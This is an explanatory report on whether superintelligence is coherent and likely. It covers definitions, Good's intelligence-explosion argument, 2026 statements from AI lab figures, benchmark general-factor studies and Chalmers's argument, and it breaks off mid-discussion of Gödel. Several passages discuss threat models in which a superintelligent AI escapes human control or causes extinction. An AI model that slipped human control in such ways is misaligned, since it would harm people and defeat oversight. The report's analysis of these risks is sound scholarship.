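# How to reason about the long-run outcomes of advanced AI, and whether superintelligence is a credible prospect

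## What superintelligence means and how the dispute began

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether people could build one, how soon, and whether they would survive doing so. Some regard it as a serious threat to humanity and others as a myth. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

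### The terms

The current use of the term "superintelligence" comes largely from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

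Wilks (2019), a computer scientist and critic of Bostrom, points out that that definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997 (Scientific American, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*), but it could not have held a conversation about the game. An AI that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not run a negotiation or plan a laboratory experiment would also fall short of the definition.

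Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A network of computers could qualify if it worked as one intellect. Others use different comparisons. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes that wording alongside an example from the MIT professor Max Tegmark, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. Outperforming everyone combined is a higher standard than outperforming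 the best individual in each field.

None of these definitions requires consciousness. Bostrom's 1998 paper leaves open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences and whether it would run on digital computers or cultured brain tissue. Someone who is sure that no machine could ever feel anything can still think that a machine might plan and invent better than any human. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise separates the aim of general intelligence from what the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands.

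Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in how many tasks the AI must match humans on (most or nearly all) and which humans it must match (ordinary adults or trained professionals), so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition. Superintelligence is AI beyond that level, which OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described as "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

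Two more terms describe how AI might get from one to the other. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system does the research to design and train a more capable successor, which then does the same. AI already writes code and runs experiments for its developers, but Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* noted in November 2026 that no AI had yet developed its own successor without people.

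An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and takes AI far beyond human level in a short time. For example, suppose every generation of AI brings an equal gain in ability and the first takes twelve months to produce. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the intervals are twelve months, six, three and so on, and any number of generations fits inside two years. If each takes 50% longer than the one before, the intervals are twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months. AI is still improving itself in the second case, but progress is slowing, so it isn't an intelligence explosion.

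Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its main title with his later book, described the fast version, in which a "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, each cycle runs faster than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. He called this "the singularity hypothesis" and treated it as one type of scenario, alongside a more gradual transition involving many systems. A good argument against an explosion therefore does not rule out superintelligence arriving by the slower route.

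### From Good's argument to a book about extinction

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave talks on the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1962 and 1963. He finished revising the text in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by recommending that such a machine be built: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

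His argument, which Müller reprints, takes only a few lines. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

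Up to the point where the machine designs a better machine, this is hard to fault, because the definition already includes skill at designing machines. The weight falls on "unquestionably". That a machine *could* design a better one does not settle how much better, how long the work would take, or how many chips and experiments it would need along the way. Those few lines don't address any of this, and a good deal of the later dispute is about exactly these gaps. (The philosopher David Chalmers recast the argument as explicit premises in 2010, which makes the gaps easier to see.)

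Good's record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. He also expected the first one to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes the artificial neural networks behind the leading AI systems of the 2020s.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it to mean the point past which our existing models of the world stop working because something more intelligent than us is driving events. He saw four ways to reach it: AI itself, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or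 after 2030.

Vinge credited Good with the essence of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also predicted that, if he were wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to push it further, and nothing would ever "wake up". The phrase "wake up" conflates intelligence with consciousness, which the definitions above keep apart, but the rest of the prediction is a usable test of his view.

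Bostrom's predictions about timing became less specific over the years. The 1998 paper made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, based mostly on estimates of the brain's processing power and the growth of computer hardware. In the 2009 essay, he wrote that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that probably nobody was in a position to know which. His best-selling 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, emphasised the dangers. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summed up its thesis as the claim that true artificial intelligence, if achieved, might be more dangerous than every earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a reply to the book, the AI developer Goertzel took it to favour heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps restricting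 the work to a small set of government-approved researchers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, went further in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, arguing that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, humans will go extinct. Within sixty years, the literature had moved from the claim that human survival depends on building the machine to the claim that it depends on not building it. Good and his successors agree that the machine would far surpass human intelligence. They disagree about whether it would be docile, a condition Good covered in half a sentence.

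### Myth, threat and neither

People who call superintelligence a myth, as Kelly (2017) does in the subtitle of *The AI Cargo Cult*, generally hold that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, each tied to particular tasks and surroundings. On this view, a machine far beyond us in everything is a fantasy, and no engineering trend leads to one. People who see a serious threat hold that the human brain is not the upper limit of intelligence, that well-funded companies are trying to build machines that surpass it, and that nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable system reliably do what people want.

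Many people hold neither view. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity by 2045, focuses mainly on its benefits. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September 2026 that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, but this doesn't address whether machines could ever reach them. Müller doubts much of the story and notes that few people have investigated its assumptions in detail, yet he thinks a risk with such a high impact deserves discussion even if its probability is very low.

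### Autumn 2026

Although Bostrom's book sold well, the argument remained fairly specialised for another decade. Then on 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned in a public thread. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives voice fears in private that they soften for the press, and that Anthropic understands the stakes but feels locked in a race to reach superintelligence first. He thought the outcome was still open, called himself optimistic about coordination between laboratories, and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

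Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a related post that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. His estimate is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It isn't a measurement, so its worth depends on the reasoning behind it.

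The second event began on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Accounts of the proof's status conflicted. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote that nobody had checked it. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that it had passed several important computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. Outlook India still described the hypothesis as unsolved. A valid proof would be strong evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but not necessarily about what it can do in other domains.

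Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, drew a much wider conclusion two days later. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that the gaps still keeping models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. He also rejected as lazy the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and only safety is left to work out.

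Wang runs a laboratory that is trying to build what he warned about, so he has seen more than most people, but he also has an interest in how the public sees it. Common Dreams collected reactions to his statement. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with it but remarked that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence is coming at all and said the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Sceptics can also point to Wang's own list of gaps, because if the remaining work is experiments, which need time and equipment, it may take quite a while.

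On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which developers could raise as confidence in safety grows. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments and independent testing, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

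Both "1000x smarter" and a legal limit on smartness assume a numerical scale of intelligence, and it is far from obvious that one exists. So the first step in judging the dispute is to state the claim precisely enough for it to be true or false. The next is to examine the premises of the argument, models of self-improvement, the record of measured progress, and what greater intelligence could achieve. It makes sense to estimate the danger, describe long-run outcomes, and weigh the experts and their motives only after that. The report then applies these steps to a 2026 exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Scott Alexander, and ends by asking how to teach such reasoning and what the arguments and evidence support.

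## Stating the claim so that it can be true or false

"Superintelligence is coming" looks like one prediction, but it contains at least five claims, and a person who calls it a myth may be denying only one of them. Written out separately, they are:

1. The idea is coherent. The words "greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains" pick out something definite, so that (borderline cases aside) a given machine either fits them or doesn't.
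2. The thing is possible. No law of physics or limit of computation stops people from building such a machine.
3. Someone will build it by a stated date.
4. It will arrive soon after human-level AI, within a stated number of months or years.
5. It will be powerful enough to remake the world, or dangerous to the people in it.

If the concept of superintelligence is incoherent, superintelligence is impossible and won't arrive by 2040, so showing that the concept is incoherent would settle the whole dispute. The claims about speed and power concern what would happen if human-level AI or superintelligence arrived, so they could be true even if neither arrives this century. Someone can consistently give superintelligence a 10% chance of existing by 2040 and think that, if it did exist, it would more likely than not be a disaster. A powerful machine also need not be dangerous, since it could be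 enormously powerful and do exactly what people want.

### Which claim a dismissal denies

Most public dismissals of superintelligence are about when it will arrive, such as Melanie Mitchell's remark that current systems are "nowhere near" human generality. Others reject a particular route to it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January 2026 that nobody would reach human-level intelligence by training large language models, or by training on text alone. But he was also promoting a new venture that aims to learn models of the physical world from video, which he called the next AI revolution, according to Fortune (2026). His argument implies a later date for superintelligence only if the other routes take longer.

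A date also needs a definition of what is expected to arrive. In the same Fortune report, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put genuine human-level AGI five to ten years away. The Decoder reported that a month earlier his co-founder Shane Legg had said "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. The two forecasts could both be right, because handling many tasks is much easier than reaching genuine human-level AGI.

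In a passage quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues against rapid self-improvement by machines. He observes that people with IQs of 130 or 160 have never managed to raise the intelligence of someone with an IQ between 70 and 100, which ought to be an easier task. Even if that is a good reason to doubt that an intelligent machine could make itself more intelligent, human researchers could still build better machines, as they have been doing for decades.

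Some dismissals combine several denials. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* objects to the definition (a pocket calculator already exceeds human intelligence at arithmetic), the date (only narrow AI exists), the power (a machine with an IQ of 3,000 could not use it in our world) and the speed (improvements will come gradually). It ends by conceding that nobody can definitively refute the speculation. Each objection needs its own evidence, and some have held up better than others. The page describes AI systems as typically useless outside the one task their developers built them for, which was fair for chess programs but doesn't describe the language models that now write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts.

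Believers make the same mistake in reverse when they treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the rest. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports on a group of academics who argue that current language models already have general intelligence, to the extent that individual humans do. They also complain that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. Even if they are right about today's models, it doesn't follow that anything far beyond human ability is close.

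### Kelly's counter-claims

If the idea of superintelligence is confused, none of the other questions matters. A 2017 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly is one of the most discussed attempts to show that the idea is confused. Kelly attributes five assumptions to people who expect superhuman AI soon, and answers each with what he calls a heresy.

| What believers assume, according to Kelly | His counter-claim | What it would undermine |
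|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Coherence |
| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either | Coherence and possibility |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other materials | Date |
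| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | Possibility, if the limits lie close to human level |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Speed and power |

Kelly's argument depends mostly on his claim that intelligence has many dimensions. He complains that Bostrom and others draw it as a single line, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, as though they were measuring loudness in decibels. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but in most other ways it is much less intelligent than we are. Kelly expects AI to develop in the same way, into hundreds of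 new kinds of mind, each better than people in some respects and worse in others.

Only part of Kelly's argument is about whether "smarter than humans" is a coherent idea. He also forecasts that no one entity will do everything we do better, just as two centuries of industry have produced no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task. He calls an AI singularity highly unlikely, though with a probability "greater than zero". He could not make these forecasts if "smarter than humans" were meaningless, because a forecast that no machine will outdo people at everything makes sense only if the idea of such a machine does.

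He bases the forecast on an engineering trade-off. He argues that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will always do worse than specialised ones. That's plausible, but superintelligence doesn't have to beat specialised machines. A general system that plays chess worse than a dedicated chess program can still beat every human player.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied soon afterwards in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence could exist even if all five assumptions were false and all five counter-claims true, because it would only need to outperform us, not be humanlike or unlimited. He left open whether machine intelligence must always be a bundle of separate abilities, but he rejected the inference that if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless.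 He gave the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit accurately and with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because they all beat him at every component.

Felten also treated timing and possibility as separate questions. He wrote that the singularity was not imminent, and in the same paragraph called it "almost certain" that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours.

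A reader commenting below the post fairly points out that people know roughly which skills make up centre-field play but have no agreed list for intelligence. It is therefore unclear how anyone would check that a machine was ahead on all the skills intelligence involves.

### A comparison on five tasks

Suppose a test consists of five tasks, and a human expert scores 70 on each. Two AI systems take the same test.

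| | Proving theorems | Writing software | Negotiating a contract | Answering medical questions | Planning an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| System B | 95 | 92 | 80 | 88 | 75 |

System A averages 74, so it is ahead of the expert if all five tasks count equally. If planning an experiment counts double, A's average drops to about 68 and the expert is ahead. Neither weighting is a mistake, since a software company and a biology laboratory would have good reasons to choose differently. Kelly is right about A, because "Is A smarter than the expert?" has no answer until somebody says what the weights are for.

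System B beats the expert on every task, by between 5 and 25 points, so no choice of weights can put the expert ahead. In symbols, if *x*ᵢ > *y*ᵢ for every task *i*, then Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ > Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ for any non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that are not all zero. Mathematicians call this dominance. B also matches A at proving theorems and beats it on everything else. The many-dimensions objection therefore rules out only some comparisons.

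Dominance shows who is ahead but not by how much, and the definition of superintelligence requires a system to be "greatly" ahead. Scores of 75 and 70 don't settle whether the gap is that large. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small difference in benchmark score can reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. If the testers rescaled the scores for each task without changing their order, B would still dominate, but the measured size of its lead would change. For this reason, Alexandr Wang's phrase "1000x smarter" has no clear meaning, even if a machine does one day beat people at everything. Win rates are more useful. "Beats the best human negotiators in 99 of 100 blind trials" is a definite claim about the size of a lead,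 although it applies to only one task.

More tasks make dominance harder to achieve. If B took a sixth test, on reading facial expressions, and scored 50, it would no longer dominate an expert who scored 70. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, use this point to make a more careful version of Kelly's objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to sort and weigh them, so any formula that gave a machine an overall score would have an equally plausible rival that gave a very different score. The phrase "virtually all domains" has a similar problem, since someone has to decide what counts as one domain before anyone can count them.

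They are surely right that no single correct scale exists, but they accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That comparison holds under every reasonable weighting, and a sufficiently capable machine could be more intelligent than humans in the same sense. Their own conclusion about superintelligence is also a forecast. They expect machines far ahead of us in many areas and still behind in some, and think this "much likelier" than a machine that outperforms us at virtually every intellectual task.

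Two common arguments are unreliable when machines are this lopsided. A model's ridiculous mistake doesn't show that it is unintelligent overall, just as optical illusions don't show that humans are. Nor is a high IQ score proof of broad ability, because even if IQ tests track wider abilities in people, they may not in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also pass on the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who waits for AI to become humanlike before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard, because AI may never go through a humanlike stage. A system like A might be powerful or dangerous despite its weak spots.

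### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning software, made a more radical objection in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that "general" intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body, he argued, would probably not survive long on the seabed. In support he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems.

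Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem is true, but "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, where a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss. Our world has patterns, so some methods work on a far wider range of problems than others.

His example compares ways of predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, and does very well if the coin has that bias. Laplace's rule of succession instead estimates the bias from the tosses so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads, so 150 heads and 75 tails yield 151/227, or about two-thirds. It soon does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But if the tosses alternate between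 heads and tails, Laplace's rule stays near one half, while a person spots the pattern within a dozen tosses. Each predictor is more general than the one before, and does only slightly worse on the coins that the earlier one predicts well.

I think this fully answers the theorem, but it is a weaker answer to Chollet's broader point, because the tasks that matter to people don't differ in the tidy ways that coin tosses do. Yudkowsky's other example addresses that point better. Humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it. People might also learn to steer a robotic octopus from a console, even if a human brain could not control a real octopus's body.

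In a 2026 paper, LeCun and colleagues revived the view that human intelligence is specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they argue that evolution made us specialists and that we can't see our own blind spots. Their proposed replacement for AGI has "superhuman" in its name, which suggests that this view does little to rule out machines that surpass us. If humans are specialists, matching them is a narrower target than the term "general intelligence" implies. Chollet does establish that a score means little unless we know the setting in which it was achieved, so anyone making a claim about superintelligence should state which tools, data and equipment the system will have.

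### Whether abilities come together

How often we should expect a system like B rather than one like A depends on whether strength in one task goes with strength in others. Suppose a system has an even chance of beating the expert on each of twenty tasks. If the results are independent, its chance of winning all twenty is about one in a million. If a single underlying strength decides all twenty results, the chance is one in two.

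The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this effect by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first principal component. With ten unrelated tests, it would capture about a tenth of the variation. In human studies it typically captures 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

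The animal evidence is thinner. Krakauer cites a study that found a general factor in mice, but this shows only that a mouse that is good at one task tends to be good at others. It doesn't help rank mice against crows. Researchers have also looked for general intelligence across many species, but its interpretation is disputed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the correlations between species as poor. The New Atlantis, in a post siding with Kelly, points out that dogs read human tone and gesture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools in ways that dogs cannot. This evidence does little to undermine Kelly's line-up of animals.

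AI models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyses the scores of 77 openly available language models from 21 families on standard benchmarks (shared sets of test questions) in general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. All were base models, which had not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three captured about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, while the next two gave more weight to reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

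Those models are long out of date, but later analyses mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 and found that all twelve benchmarks correlated positively with one another, including four that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. A plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in models' scores on one of those four. Several factors predicted those scores slightly better than the average did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component explains only about half the variance. It also reports a faint second component, marking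 models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics, which a colleague of the author recognised as the profile of Anthropic's Claude.

Part of the correlation comes from the passage of time. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so Epoch AI warns that a sample spanning several years will show strong correlations even if models released around the same time differ in interesting ways. When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 complete sets of scores, the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly argues that the usual methods don't properly separate a model's scale from its capabilities. Krakauer found that the first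 component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% once developers began training models specifically to reason. This might mean that AI is becoming more specialised, but he had only eight models for the first figure and four for the second.

Finding a common factor also doesn't establish what causes it. Epoch AI's author describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability drives performance everywhere, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" one, every ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though the author takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one. The difference matters for forecasting because a machine that kept improving at mathematics and programming would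 also improve at negotiating in a deep world, but would have to be trained to negotiate in a contingent one.

The choice of tests also limits the result. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, but declined to call it artificial general intelligence. Their benchmarks were too similar to each other, and they thought a real test would have to include spatial as well as verbal ability.

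A more serious problem for comparing AI with people is that these studies measure only how models differ from one another, so a weakness that every model shares doesn't show up. Suppose system A had two predecessors that scored 10 and 20 points lower on every task. Scores on the five tasks would correlate perfectly across the three systems, and the first component would account for all the variation, yet A would still plan experiments far worse than the human expert. The common factor makes it reasonable to rank AI models on one rough scale, as Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But it doesn't place humans on that scale or guarantee that the top-ranked model is more like B than like A.

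### Rewriting a vague claim

Wang announced that "superintelligence is arriving" without giving a date, a list of tasks or a measure of success, so no event could show the claim to be wrong. A testable version might read: "By the end of 2035, one AI system will win at least 90% of blind comparisons with leading specialists on at least 95 of 100 cognitive tasks, using the same tools and budget as the specialists." A panel from many professions would choose the tasks in advance.

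The numbers and the panel are arbitrary, but the forecaster can test how much that matters by asking a second panel for a different hundred tasks. A system that passes both lists is like B, and disagreements about how to weight the tasks won't change the verdict. If it passes only one, it is like A, and people should argue about the particular tasks it fails. Five failures out of a hundred might be trivial, or they might include planning the experiments that further progress depends on.

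## Setting out the argument for superintelligence as premises

A claim about superintelligence that is definite enough to be true or false still needs reasons to support it. Good gave his in a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the same reasoning in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (This is a higher bar than Bostrom's, since a machine could greatly exceed us in virtually every domain without opening a gap of that size.) In slightly simplified wording, the argument runs:

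1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater gets in the way.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater gets in the way.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater gets in the way.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater gets in the way.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means roughly within centuries. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 above one half. Because the argument allows for centuries, showing that superintelligence won't arrive by 2040 wouldn't refute it, nor does the argument support a date like 2030.

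A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war. Others are motivational, such as a lack of interest or a ban like the one on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants governments to adopt. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they thought the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

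The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009 and was scathing. By his account, Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and the clause about defeaters reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless it isn't. The published paper addresses most of these objections. It defines the levels, though only roughly. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on the paper, replaced Chalmers's mouse with an ant without changing the reasoning. The paper also restricts defeaters to things that block the use of a capacity. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be close to trivial.

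Pigliucci's complaint still applies to shortages. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a lack of resources might count as a defeater, or might mean that the capacity was never there. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, the argument could be sound and superintelligence might still never arrive. It is safer to treat bottlenecks as reasons to doubt a premise.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement has to be about the premises. If AI arrives, AI leads to AI+, and AI+ leads to AI++, then AI++ arrives, as long as each term keeps its meaning throughout and no defeater occurs.

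### Reaching human level

Chalmers offers two arguments that people will build AI. One relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The first premise is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws. The second is that people will eventually be able to emulate that machine. The third is that an emulation that behaved as a human does would count as AI, since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This standard sets aside John Searle's objection that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing, but a machine that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

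The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem with this in the symposium. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, so our own existence is weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence that it is fairly easy. In his reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that such doubts leave the evolutionary argument in a secondary role, and he rested the premise mainly on emulation.

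Few people would now argue for the premise from emulation. Chalmers listed machine learning as another possible route, but said that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Machine learning has since produced the language models of 2026, and what they can already do is the strongest reason to expect human-level AI. Emulation still matters as an answer to people who say that human-level AI is impossible in principle. To refute the premise, they have to show that no machine of any design could match human performance, because if one method fails, there are still centuries in which to find another.

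### Arguments that machines cannot get there

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. An experienced driver sees at once which things on the road matter, because she has a body and a lifetime of getting about in the world. If programmers tried to write her skill down as rules, they would need further rules for when to apply each one, and so on without end.

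This was a powerful criticism of the AI of his day, which consisted largely of hand-written rules. But it rules out human-level AI only if no machine could acquire skill in any other way, or if intelligence needs a body that engineers could never supply. Chalmers answers that Dreyfus allowed for the brain being a different kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, and that people could build such a system too. If bodies and cultures turn out to be essential, Chalmers adds, engineers can put the machine in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain.

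The leading AI models are neural networks that learn from examples, so their success supports what Dreyfus said about rules. It also counts against the stronger claim that everyday understanding requires a body, since models that learned mostly from text now draft contracts and answer medical questions. It is much weaker evidence about skills such as nursing or plumbing. Yann LeCun favors learning from video because he similarly suspects that text leaves too much out.

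The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, *G*, which in effect states that the system cannot prove *G*. The system cannot prove it, so *G* is true. Lucas argued that a human mind cannot be equivalent to any such system *F*, because *F* cannot prove its own sentence *G*, but we can see that *G* is true.

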